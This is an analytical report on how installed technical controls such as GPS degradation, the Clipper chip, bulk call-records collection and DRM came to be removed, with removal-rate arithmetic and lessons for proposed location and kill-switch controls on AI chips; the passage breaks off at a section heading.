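# Technical controls that were installed and later removed, and what they imply for AI chips

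## What counts as removing an installed control

Governments and companies sometimes build in features that let them limit, watch or disable a product after someone else has bought it. A phone maker can block software it has not approved, and a military can blur a satellite signal that civilians also rely on. Such features tend to stay once installed. The ratchet is the claim that powers and controls adopted for a particular need expand easily and seldom return to their earlier level. The economist Robert Higgs, writing for Econlib, gives a measured version in which governments reversed much, but not all, of their wartime expansion when the world wars ended, so each crisis left them permanently larger.

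Some installed controls have been abandoned. In the 1990s the US government gave up on the Clipper chip, an encryption device that gave police a way to decrypt communications. In 2000 it stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. In 2019 the National Security Agency (NSA) halted a telephone-records programme rooted in Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Companies have also dropped some processor limits, copy protection on music, and requirements that games stay constantly connected to the seller.

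Whether such retreats are flukes matters to people now deciding whether to put controls into AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since 2022, but smugglers have still diverted hundreds of thousands of them. Tavenner reported in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026) that US policymakers increasingly favour technical checks on where a chip is. NVIDIA, the leading designer of these chips, objects. Its August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, describes a hardwired kill switch as "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and cites Clipper as the warning from history. Most of NVIDIA's case concerns security, but it rests partly on permanence, and Clipper is an odd precedent for that because the chip had disappeared by 1996. If controls are never removed, a legislature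 that installs one is deciding for all its successors, so it helps to know whether any are removed, which ones, and why.

### Authority, operation, capability

An installed control is a technical feature, in a product or network already in use, that lets someone other than the user limit, watch or disable its use. A lock that the owner sets does not qualify. NVIDIA similarly distinguishes a kill switch from the "find my phone" feature, which a phone's owner can turn off. Inspections do not qualify either, and this distinction matters because the chip-security bill before Congress covers both inspections and technical features. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes a committee version whose definition of a "chip security mechanism" includes periodic on-site audits as well as software and hardware. Audits end when the auditors stop coming, but removing a feature of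 the chip itself takes more work.

What counts as removing a control depends on the layer. Legal authority is the rule or contract that permits the control. Operation is its actual use. Capability is the hardware, software or data that make it possible. One layer can be removed while the others remain.

Suppose a country requires every new excavator to carry a radio lock, so that the police can send a signal to shut off the engine of a stolen one. The owner cannot override the lock. The law is the authority, the police signals are the operation, and the receiver in the engine and the codes that trigger it are the capability. Some years later, 50,000 excavators carry the lock.

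The law could lapse while the lock still works. The police would no longer be allowed to send the signal, but the receiver would still respond to anyone with the codes, whether the manufacturer, a dishonest employee or a thief. Parliament could restore the whole system with a single vote, because no engineering work would be needed.

Alternatively, the law stays in force but the police stop using the lock, perhaps because they have halted too many rightful owners. This is called suspension, meaning that the control stops operating but the capability remains. Someone digging a trench would notice no difference from removal until the police started using the lock again.

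The manufacturer might also remove the lock by building new excavators without a receiver and having mechanics take the receiver out of old ones. Restoring the control would then require a new design, a new production run and a recall. If nobody pays the mechanics, though, only new excavators will lack the receiver, and at 5,000 replacements a year the last locked excavator will stay in service for about a decade.

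In a replacement, one control ends and another serving the same purpose takes its place. Suppose the police system ends, and insurers then refuse to cover any excavator without a tracker that lets them shut it down. The installer, legal basis and hardware are all different, but the owner is in roughly the same position as before.

A control is removed when it ends at one or more of the three layers, so the word "removal" is unclear unless the writer specifies the layer. A headline saying that a government has "ended" a control could describe the first, second or fourth of the excavator's fates, as well as the one that owners probably have in mind.

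The effect of ending operation depends on how engineers build the lock. The excavator above runs unless it receives a signal. If it instead needed fresh permission every week to run, all 50,000 machines would stop when the police switched off their system. With this design, someone has to change the capability before operation can end without harming the owners, for instance by sending out a last software update that deletes the check. Games that need the seller's server work this way, and so do some proposals for AI chips.

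Exit is the ability of buyers to switch to a product without the control. If importers sell excavators with no lock, builders can buy those, and the domestic manufacturer may lobby to drop the lock rather than lose the market. Exit can therefore create pressure for removal, but by itself it does nothing for people who already own a locked machine.

A control withdrawn before launch does not count as removed. If a minister announces the excavator lock but drops the plan after manufacturers protest, before any machine carries it, there is no installed control to remove. *Destabilisation and discontinuation of and by innovation*, a 2026 handbook chapter on how technologies end, calls innovations that never launch "nonstarts" and separates them from promising ones that fail during implementation and from established systems that decline. Counting nonstarts as removals would make removal look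 easier than it is, since nobody has yet bought the equipment, trained staff on it or come to depend on it. Clipper, which the government introduced in 1993 and which was gone three years later, is a borderline case.

### How the layers came apart in practice

In the GPS case, the US government first stopped using the control but left the capability on the satellites in orbit. It had intentionally degraded the public signal for national security reasons, a practice called Selective Availability, and it stopped on every satellite at once a few minutes after the end of May 1, 2000. On September 17, 2001, six days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the board that then oversaw GPS issued a notice, which the government's page *Selective Availability* reproduces. The board said that the policy had not changed and that the government had no intent to degrade the signal again. It also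 reminded users that the system remained responsive to the National Command Authorities, meaning the president and the secretary of defence, so the government could still break its promise to civil users.

The ability to degrade the civil GPS signal was removed later, and only from new satellites. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007), President Bush accepted a Defense Department recommendation to stop buying satellites with that ability. The control was also partly replaced. According to *Selective Availability*, the military committed to ways of denying GPS to an adversary within one region instead of degrading it worldwide.

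The order was nearly the reverse for the telephone records. Section 215 let the government obtain a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to certain intelligence investigations, and the NSA relied on it to collect records of Americans' calls in bulk. Congress narrowed the collection in 2015 with the USA Freedom Act. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, found that the NSA suspended the narrower collection in early 2019. *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* adds that by the end of the board's review the agency had also announced the decommissioning of the equipment it used to gather the records from phone companies. Operation and capability therefore both ended before the legal authority, which expired on March 15, 2020.

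Section 215 expired because of a sunset clause, a provision that ends a legal authority on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) reports that Congress first set Section 215 to expire at the end of 2005 and then extended it at least eight times, once after letting it lapse for a day. When the final date passed, the law reverted to its wording of October 25, 2001. Investigators could still get some business records under an older power, but it covered only hotels, storage facilities, vehicle-rental firms, and carriers such as airlines and bus companies, and it set a stricter standard of proof.

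Even after Section 215 expired on March 15, 2020, a grandfather clause let the government keep using it for investigations that began, and offences that took place, before that date. The Department of Justice (2020) told two senators that October that the FBI had not used the expired powers in any new investigation. In a limited number of older ones, the government had continued to seek orders under them, and the surveillance court had granted those orders. Old investigations can stay open for a long time, so March 15, 2020 is a firm end date only for new cases.

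Gravey and Jordan (2019), in *Policy dismantling at EU level*, use a definition of dismantling that covers cutting and weakening a policy as well as removing it. They also identify symbolic dismantling, in which politicians commission a report or announce future cuts and deliberately do nothing more. For an installed control, the equivalent is an announcement that changes none of the three layers, and it does not count as removal.

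Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser (2014), in *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem*, point out that discontinued systems leave remnants. Nuclear waste outlasts the reactors, and some countries still spray DDT against disease-carrying insects under an exception to the international ban on its use in farming. They call managing such remnants aftercare, and argue that ending one system of governance usually means starting another to manage the ending. An installed control also leaves remnants, such as stored call records, copies of keys, or old devices that nobody will pay to modify.

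### The technologies

Key escrow is encryption in which a third party holds a copy of the key so that authorities can obtain it, normally with a court order. The third party can read the user's messages, and so can anyone who persuades or forces it to hand over the key, or who steals the key. The Clipper chip worked this way. The government's access depended on both the chip and the stored keys, so destroying the stored keys would have ended that access without any change to the telephones.

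Digital rights management (DRM) means technical limits on copying or using a purchased digital work. A song with DRM may play only on devices that the seller has authorised. Always-online DRM lets a program run only while it is connected to the seller's server, so the buyer, like the excavator owner who needs weekly permission, depends on the seller's continued approval. The legal authority for DRM is usually a contract, the licence terms that the buyer accepts, and a company can end it without asking a legislature.

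Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip, or of its firmware (the low-level software that runs it), that verify or enforce rules about where or how the chip operates. Ordinary products already contain them. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware keeps unauthorised applications off the device. One of the simpler proposals for AI chips is location verification, in which a server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres of the server, but not where in that area it is.

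*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification or enforcement, ranging from existing data-centre practices to ideas with no clear route to a working product. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters for counting computations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough chips carried them. Many of these mechanisms are therefore not yet installed controls, so designers can still address the question of removal.

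### Questions and evidence

The same six questions apply to every case. The first is who installed the control, because a state and a company answer to different people and lose different things by keeping it. The second is how many devices or people it reached, which indicates how much there was to undo. The third is who paid for it. Owners have a reason to remove a control that costs them money every year, but an installer may not be bothered by costs that fall on users. The fourth is who had the power to end it, which may have been a single official, a legislature, a court or a firm's management. The last two follow from the definitions above and are which layer ended and what, if anything, replaced it.

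No single kind of evidence answers all of these questions. Theory and counts of past programmes help estimate how often controls persist, but they do little to explain why a particular one ended. Interviews and archives, the main sources on Clipper, are good evidence of motives and of disputes within a government, though participants tend to remember their own part favourably. Official auditors can uncover costs and errors that an agency would not volunteer, as they did with the telephone records, but secrecy limits what they may publish.

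Outsiders can observe GPS receivers and processors directly. A GPS receiver that becomes more accurate overnight is very good evidence that the control has stopped operating, but it doesn't show that the control can no longer be used. Sales data can show how buyers responded when music companies dropped copy protection, if the analyst can separate that response from other market changes that year. Company records and announcements give the precise date of a policy change, but they include only the reasons the company chose to give.

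All of these cases drew interest because the controls ended, so even a perfect account of each would not show how common such endings are. It also would not establish what caused them, since a condition present in every removal may be just as common among controls that stayed. The comparison therefore has to include similar controls that survived.

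## What theory and counts of past programmes say about persistence

Robert Higgs set out the ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan*, his 1987 history of how the US government grew in the twentieth century. Hall and Yonk's *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (2025) describes the ratchet as a framework that combines crises, constraints on government, and ideology, meaning people's beliefs about what government should do. According to a summary of Higgs's book from the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, the US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 by conventional measures.

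In this argument, a government grows at its ordinary pace until a war or depression creates a demand for action and people who would normally resist new powers give way. Government then expands quickly and stays large while the crisis lasts. Afterwards it shrinks only partway, and ordinary growth resumes from a higher level.

"Partway" is relative to the size government would have reached without the crisis. Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff and grows by 2% a year. A war takes it to 3,000, and five years after the war began it has cut back to 1,400. Without the war it would have had about 1,100 staff, so the ratchet effect is the difference of about 300.

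Higgs argued that the retreat is incomplete because the crisis changes institutions and beliefs. New offices acquire staff and clients, courts uphold powers they might once have struck down, and voters get used to things that would have alarmed them ten years earlier. Higgs also argued that governments in a crisis prefer commands to taxes because a command, unlike a tax, has no visible price. Installed controls fit this argument well, since a legislature can require a lock in every new excavator without spending anything, and the owners pay for it in the price of the machine.

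The theory has weaknesses. Nobody can observe the path a government would have taken without a crisis, so the size of the ratchet can only be estimated. Crises can also push governments the other way, as when an economic slump leads to deregulation. Higgs's claim is about government as a whole, which can grow while many of its parts disappear, as long as new ones arrive faster. Someone deciding whether to install a particular control needs to know how long individual parts last.

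### Why removal is difficult

A control might outlast its purpose partly because the people who benefit from it are few and organised. Suppose the excavator lock costs each of 50,000 owners $20 a year, and the money goes to the contractor that runs the system. The contractor has a strong reason to lobby to keep its $1 million a year, but no owner will travel to the capital over $20. Political scientists have long given a similar explanation for why agencies survive. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) traces the idea to Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1950 that agencies draw the power to survive from legislators, clients and other interested groups. Paul Light, a professor of public service, says in Government Executive's *Flattening Government* (2011) that members of Congress defend the programmes they created against any attempt to consolidate them.

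An agency can also find a new purpose. In late 1973, the US government set up what became the Federal Energy Administration to deal with the Arab oil embargo, and expected to need it for a couple of years. By 1976, when Washington Monthly published *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire*, the embargo was over and the agency had taken up energy independence, a goal with no obvious end date.

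Installing a control also changes what the remaining options cost, although the money spent on installation is gone whether the control stays or not and in principle should not affect the decision. If removing each excavator's receiver takes $100 of a mechanic's time, stripping the whole fleet costs $5 million, as much as running the system for five more years. A government short of money this year may keep paying the smaller annual running cost indefinitely.

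Carpenter and Lewis found this pattern among agencies. Closing an agency means paying severance, placating its clients and finding someone else to do the work that the law still requires. In 1996 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress that abolishing her department would raise costs in the short term and save little later. In the data, agencies were less at risk of closure when the deficit was high, the opposite of what we would expect if closure were mainly a way to save money.

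Fear of blame may be the strongest obstacle to removing a security control. An official who removes a safeguard shortly before an attack will have to explain the decision for years, even if the safeguard would have made no difference, while one who keeps a useless safeguard will probably never have to explain it. This is plausible, but the agency counts do not test it, and they include cases where blame led to removal because a disaster discredited the safeguard that was supposed to prevent it. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, for example, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which had supervised the failed lenders.

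### How often agencies and programmes end

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the best-known count in *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976). He compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15%, were gone by 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found far more terminations. Of the 426 federal agencies he followed, all created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by 1997. The article gives the share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His sample ranges from cabinet departments to large offices, and excludes advisory commissions, research and educational institutions, and programmes too small for the government's official manual.

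Most of the disagreement comes from how Kaufman and Lewis built their samples. Kaufman counted agencies at two dates fifty years apart, so he was likely to miss short-lived ones, such as an agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943. Lewis followed each agency from its creation. The agencies in Kaufman's 1923 count had also already survived their early years, and some were decades old. Lewis adds that older agencies were more likely to be based on a statute, and he found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Kaufman also left out independent agencies, which may be less secure than those inside a department.

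Lewis's definition of death is also fairly broad. An agency counts as dead if it disappears with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change, even if its staff and some of its work carry on elsewhere. It does not count as dead if it is only renamed or transferred whole. Under this definition the Interstate Commerce Commission died in 1995, although a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining duties. In this report's terms, that is a replacement. Lewis's 59% is therefore good evidence that organisations are fragile, but much weaker evidence that governments give up powers.

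Politics mainly predicted whether an agency ended. An agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67% higher when the president's party differed from that of the president in office at the agency's creation. The risk more than tripled when one party had controlled both the presidency and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party now controlled both.

A programme is closer to an installed control than an agency is, because it is something the government does rather than an office. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes a 2010 study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, which covered all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. The study found that eliminations, cuts and alterations were all common, and more so after control of Congress changed hands. Eliminations spiked in the first year of the Reagan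 administration. Lewis had found much the same pattern with different data, which makes the pattern more convincing.

This doesn't refute Higgs, because Lewis counted 426 agencies created and 251 terminated, which left 175 more than before. The government grew even though most of its new agencies were later terminated.

### The arithmetic of persistence

Small differences in the yearly risk of removal lead to large differences in how many controls survive over time. If each control has a constant chance *h* of being removed each year, the share that survives *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. After twenty years, about two thirds of controls remain if the yearly risk is 2%, compared with about one in eight if it is 10%.

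The agency studies can be compared as annual rates. Kaufman's 15% over fifty years is equivalent to about 0.32% a year. Lewis's data contain 251 endings in 6,550 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency existing for one year), or about 3.8% a year.

| Yearly chance of ending | Surviving 10 years | Surviving 20 years | Surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32% (rate implied by Kaufman) | 97% | 94% | 85% |
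| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 3.8% (rate implied by Lewis) | 68% | 46% | 14% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

Kaufman's findings suggest that a new agency will outlive the legislators who create it, but Lewis's suggest that it has a slightly less than even chance of lasting twenty years.

A constant *h* is a strong assumption. It requires that a control in its thirtieth year be as likely to end as one in its second, that every control in the group face the same risk, and that a change of government make no difference. Lewis's results contradict the last of these. Still, the assumption works for some populations. *The mortality of companies*, a study of more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009, found that a firm's risk of disappearing hardly depended on its age. About half disappeared within a decade, which implies an *h* of nearly 7%.

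A sunset clause replaces the continuous risk of removal with a series of votes. If each renewal passes with probability *r*, independently of the others, a control survives *n* renewals with probability *r*^*n*. At *r* = 0.9, it has a 43% chance of surviving eight renewals (Section 215 had at least eight) and a 7% chance of surviving twenty-five. Survival also depends on how often the votes occur. At the same *r*, 12% of controls would still be in force after twenty years of annual votes, compared with 66% if votes came every five years.

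### National emergencies

US national emergencies are a useful test of annual renewal because the law requires it and the record goes back decades. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in effect, as Little recounts for History.com. One was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and made any new emergency lapse after a year unless the president renewed it.

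The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them within the previous year, and 34 had ended. The list records neither a termination nor a renewal for the other ten. Published totals of active emergencies vary slightly with the date and with how the author treats such unclear cases. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, for example, counts 48 rather than 47.

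The number has probably risen since June. On August 26, the president declared a national emergency to protect the bulk-power system, the high-voltage part of the electricity grid (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency*, 2026). That makes 48 if none of the others has lapsed. An earlier emergency on the same subject, from May 2020, is among the ten with no clear ending. The emergency declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, was renewed in September for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026).

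These emergencies are less permanent than the famous examples suggest. By the dates in the Brennan Center's list, the 81 with a clear status had been in force for a combined total of roughly 860 years, and 34 of them had ended. They therefore ended at a rate of about 4% a year, close to the rate among Lewis's agencies, most of which had no annual deadline to meet. At that rate, an emergency has about a 15% chance of lasting through 46 renewals, as the Iranian emergency of November 1979 had by late 2025, so a few very old emergencies are to be expected.

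The annual deadline performs poorly in this comparison because the president, who holds the emergency powers, also decides whether to renew them. Of the 34 endings, presidents ordered 32, one emergency expired, and Congress terminated one, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. Missing the deadline need not change much either. An emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late, and then continued as before. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) was still urging Congress to start constraining these powers in November.

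Even 4% is too high an estimate of how often the underlying restrictions ended. Presidents have declared six separate emergencies titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". Five are among the 34 endings, and the sixth, from August 2001, is still in force. Those five endings changed the legal basis for the export controls, but the system of controls continued.

The endings also tend to come in groups, so renewals can't be treated as independent. A single order in May 2003 ended three emergencies arising from the wars in the former Yugoslavia. A control that looks secure for ten years can be removed quickly once the conflict that prompted it ends.

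### Whether removal becomes less likely with age

A ratchet at the level of individual controls means that *h* falls as a control gets older, because clients accumulate, people adapt to it and the memory of doing without it fades. A low but constant *h* is not enough, because a control whose risk stays at 5% is no safer after twenty years than it was on its first day.

Anthony Downs predicted in 1967 that the older a government bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Carpenter and Lewis tested this on the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that the risk rises at first, and that over an agency's first fifty years it peaks at about year five. Their explanation is that politicians need time to find out whether an agency is failing or disobedient, and that it is worth waiting for better information because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo.

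Downs may therefore have been wrong about new agencies and partly right about old ones. If controls behave similarly, the best chance of removal comes a few years after installation, when evidence about the control is available and fewer people depend on it than will later. A first review after one year would be too early and after fifteen years too late.

The emergencies ended at a rate of about 4.7% a year in their first ten years and about 2.9% a year after that, which is weaker evidence in the same direction. Only ten of the 34 endings came after the tenth year, so the difference could easily be chance.

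The average removal rate for a group of controls can also fall over time even if no single control becomes harder to remove. Imagine 100 controls, of which 50 are unpopular and have a 20% chance of removal each year, while the other 50 have a 1% chance. In the first year the average risk is 10.5%. Ten years later it is about 3% among the survivors, because most of the unpopular controls have gone. To find out whether controls really become harder to remove, a researcher has to follow particular ones and check whether the obstacles to removing them grew.

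### Agencies and laws compared with devices

All of these figures count organisations, programmes or legal declarations rather than devices. A national emergency is a legal authority, and the list of emergencies does not show whether anyone used the powers or still has the equipment to use them. An agency can drop a control it operates without affecting its own survival. The NSA shut down its telephone-records programme and remains open, so a count of agencies would record the NSA as surviving and miss the programme's closure.

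It is just as easy to make the opposite error and count an agency as dead when its work continues. In 1977 Congress folded the Federal Energy Administration into the new Department of Energy. By Lewis's definition that can count as a death, although much of the agency's work continued in the new department.

Hardware adds a delay that none of these datasets measures. A president can end an emergency in a day by signing a document, but the excavator locks would stay in the field for years after the law ended. The yearly removal rate for a device therefore depends partly on how long the product lasts and whether its maker can change it remotely, not only on politics. A rate of 4% a year is a reasonable starting guess for how often governments end an organisation or a legal authority, but it could be far too high or far too low for a feature inside a working chip or satellite.

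## Why the Clipper chip was abandoned, according to interviews and archives

The Clipper chip lasted about three years. If controls ended at a steady rate of 4% a year, half of them would still be in place after seventeen years. The White House announced the chip on April 16, 1993, and by 1996 it had no future, although the government kept pursuing key escrow in other forms until about 1998. Some of the disagreement about why Clipper failed comes from treating the chip and the policy behind it as one thing.

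The Clipper chip was a response to a new secure telephone. In 1991 David Maher, an engineer at AT&T, realised that he could build a secure phone around a single signal-processing chip for $100 to $200, according to *Privacy on the Line* (2007), Diffie and Landau's history of wiretapping and encryption. AT&T's product, the Telephone Security Device 3600, was a one-pound box that plugged into the cord between the handset and the phone. It cost $1,295, and users only had to press a button to secure a call. The first units used DES, the federal encryption standard of the time, and had no built-in access for the police. The NSA suggested that AT&T fit some models with a new chip that provided this access.

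The FBI planned to start the market for the modified phones by buying 9,000 of them at about $1,000 each. In February 1993, about three weeks into Bill Clinton's presidency, FBI director William Sessions briefed the White House on the plan in *Clipper Encryption* (1993). The money would most likely have come from a Justice Department fund of seized assets.

### How the chip gave police access

A Clipper phone encrypted each call with a session key, an 80-bit number that the two phones agreed on for that call alone. An 80-bit key has about 17 million times as many possible values as a 56-bit DES key, so the chip protected callers well against ordinary eavesdroppers. Police access depended on a short signal, the Law Enforcement Access Field, that the chip sent before the conversation. The field held the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key, which the chip had encrypted with a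 key unique to itself. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a family key that all Clipper chips shared. A receiving chip was supposed to reject any call without a matching field, so that callers could not leave it out.

According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had requested, officers with a wiretap order would then open the field with the family key and read the chip's serial number. They would take the number and proof of the order to two escrow agents, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury. Each agent held one component of that chip's unique key. The officers could combine the two components to rebuild the key, recover the session key and listen to both sides of the call.

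The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, issued the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), which required each component of a chip's unique key to be at least 80 bits long, the same length as a session key. One component was useless without the other. But the unique key never changed, so officers who obtained it for one investigation could in principle decrypt that phone's calls until the owner replaced the phone or its chip.

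### Why hardly anyone bought it

NIST received 320 letters during the public comment period. Apart from "no comment" replies from some government agencies, all but two were hostile. The two exceptions came from Motorola and a computer science professor at Georgetown University. EPIC, a privacy group, recorded more than 50,000 responses to a petition against the chip. The government adopted the standard anyway on February 9, 1994, but made it voluntary, even for federal agencies, which could choose another way to encrypt their calls.

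Sales were poor, though the sources disagree about the total. Diffie and Landau put sales of all versions of the AT&T phone at about 17,000 by the autumn of 1995, while the National Research Council gives 10,000 to 15,000 as of early 1996. Only some of those phones contained Clipper. The FBI's 9,000 were the largest block, and most of the others were an export model without escrow, which AT&T sold in Venezuela and the Middle East. There were therefore probably not many more than 9,000 Clipper phones, and far fewer were in use. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a note by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years.

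The escrow system was expensive for so few phones. Senate testimony put the cost of the two escrow agents at $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. If the FBI's phones had been the only devices in the system, running it would have cost nearly $1,800 per phone per year, more than the price of the phone. The real figure would have been lower, because the agents also held keys for computer cards.

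Buyers had little reason to choose a phone whose calls the government could decrypt when they could buy one without that access. In 1993 the FBI concluded that Clipper could succeed only if the law banned the alternatives, according to documents obtained by EPIC in 1995 and cited in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005). Meanwhile, the administration was assuring the public that it had no plans to ban them. By July 1994 it was moving away from the chip and towards key escrow in software.

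### Key recovery and the export bargain

In July 1996 the White House announced a replacement for Clipper in which "trusted private sector parties" would hold the keys instead of government agencies. It called the new system "key recovery" instead of "escrow", and promoted it as a way to help users who lost their keys. Diffie and Landau accept that argument for stored files, because losing the only key to a file means losing the file. The argument doesn't work for phone calls, since nobody needs to decrypt a call after hanging up, and anyone who wants a record can tape the conversation at one end.

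The government couldn't force American companies to adopt key recovery without a new law, but it controlled their exports. Most large US companies sold more than half their products abroad. Making separate domestic and export versions was expensive, so export limits also tended to weaken the encryption that Americans used.

Companies could generally export encryption with keys of up to 40 bits. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let them export 56-bit products, which have 65,536 times as many possible keys, if they committed to building key recovery into future products. The offer would run for two years from January 1997, under six-month licences that a company could lose if it made no progress on key recovery. After that, any exported product with keys longer than 40 bits would need escrow.

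Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed an alliance to develop key recovery technology, and it grew to more than fifty members. Joining the alliance is poor evidence that a company wanted key recovery. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security, joined and then attacked key recovery in the New York Times in September 1997, comparing it to giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

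The policy could work across borders only if other governments accepted it, and most didn't. France supported the American proposals, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed them on civil liberties grounds. The OECD, then an organisation of 29 mostly wealthy countries, published a policy paper in May 1997 that did not endorse key escrow. The European Commission explicitly rejected it that October, arguing that people who feared monitoring might stay off the internet.

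Diffie and Landau write that key escrow "merely faded from view without being officially withdrawn or renounced". Until 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the administration promoted encryption stronger than 56 bits only if it included key recovery. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift nearly all export limits on retail encryption products, and revised rules followed in 2000.

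The standard itself remained in force for more than 21 years, until October 19, 2015, although the programme had ended long before. NIST described the standard as obsolete in *Announcing the Withdrawal of Six (6) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2015) and reported that the only organisation to comment had supported the withdrawal.

### Four explanations

For *A Milestone in Encryption Control* (2024), Craig Jarvis, a security researcher, and Keith Martin, a cryptographer, investigated why the government gave up. They approached 55 people and interviewed 11 by video between January and March 2021. The interviewees included two former NSA officials, the co-chair of Clinton's interagency encryption committee, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, Bidzos, and several people who had campaigned against the policy. Jarvis and Martin also used court records,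 press reports and private papers. They considered four explanations: the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, court cases, opposition in Congress, and industry's fear of losing foreign sales.

Dorothy Denning, who advised the FBI and supported Clipper, thought the free encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) had no effect on the policy. Philip Zimmermann's program had spread around the world despite US export rules. Criminals could use it instead of an escrowed product, which in theory could have made escrow pointless, but PGP was so hard to use that few people bothered. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, recalled that the agency worried about large companies and expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit.

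Public knowledge of cryptography also led to expert criticism of the chip. In 1994 Blaze showed that users could defeat Clipper's escrow feature. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls his discovery the "final death blow" to the chip. Jarvis and Martin disagree, because the government was still pursuing key escrow three years later and none of their interviewees named the flaw as the deciding factor. They also suspect that officials would have accepted some technical weakness in return for access.

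These two accounts can be partly reconciled, because Kehl and colleagues describe the end of the chip, while Jarvis and Martin explain the end of the whole policy. Kehl and colleagues, too, write that the government went on to try escrow in software. Blaze's discovery may have hastened the end of the chip without doing much to end the policy, though poor sales would probably have ended the chip anyway.

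The court cases concerned export controls, the government's main means of pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish encryption code, and in April 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code was speech. A judge in Washington had dismissed a similar suit by the engineer Phil Karn a month earlier. The Bernstein ruling could have undermined the export bargain if higher courts had upheld it, but the litigation was unfinished when the administration gave up on key escrow. Bruce McConnell, co-chair of the interagency committee, said that the policy papers sent to senior officials and the president never mentioned the cases as material to key escrow.

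The earlier academic explanation gave more weight to Congress. In 2003 Vandana Pednekar-Magal and Peter Shields argued that the White House knew that if it didn't end the policy, Congress would do so by passing the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill. They also thought that support from other governments might have persuaded Congress to support the policy. Jarvis and Martin reply that nobody could be sure the bill would pass. Congress had been considering rival encryption bills since 1995, some to tighten controls and some to loosen them, and had enacted none.

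### Why industry's objection carried weight

Jarvis and Martin conclude that fear of losing foreign sales was decisive. American technology companies argued that foreign customers would not buy products that the US government could unlock, and that other suppliers were ready to serve them. A software trade group had counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market in 1993, against 133 American ones. Microsoft led the lobbying, much of it through trade associations. McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor", and Denning thought industry's role was perhaps the largest.

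The argument also appealed to officials who cared mainly about security. William Reinsch, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, recalled thinking that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one that the government knew nothing about. If American companies had lost the market, the government would therefore have lost intelligence as well as tax revenue.

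Nobody seems to have tested the claim about lost sales. Baker said that "nobody looked too closely" at it, and suggested that a company could have escrowed keys locally, so that Turkish courts controlled access to products sold in Turkey. Jim Dempsey, a civil liberties lawyer who had worked for a House committee, said that the argument became almost impossible to overcome, whether or not it was true. An advisory committee reported in 1998 that export controls were having a "palpable" commercial effect, but by then the policy was already fading, and the finding was about export controls in general. The interviews are good evidence that officials feared losing sales, but not of how large the loss would have been.

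Organised interests usually favour keeping a control, but they opposed key escrow because it threatened a few rich and well-organised companies. The police would have benefited, but they had hardly any escrowed phones to tap, and Denning recalled that the FBI was not having much trouble with encryption at the time.

### How far to trust the interviews

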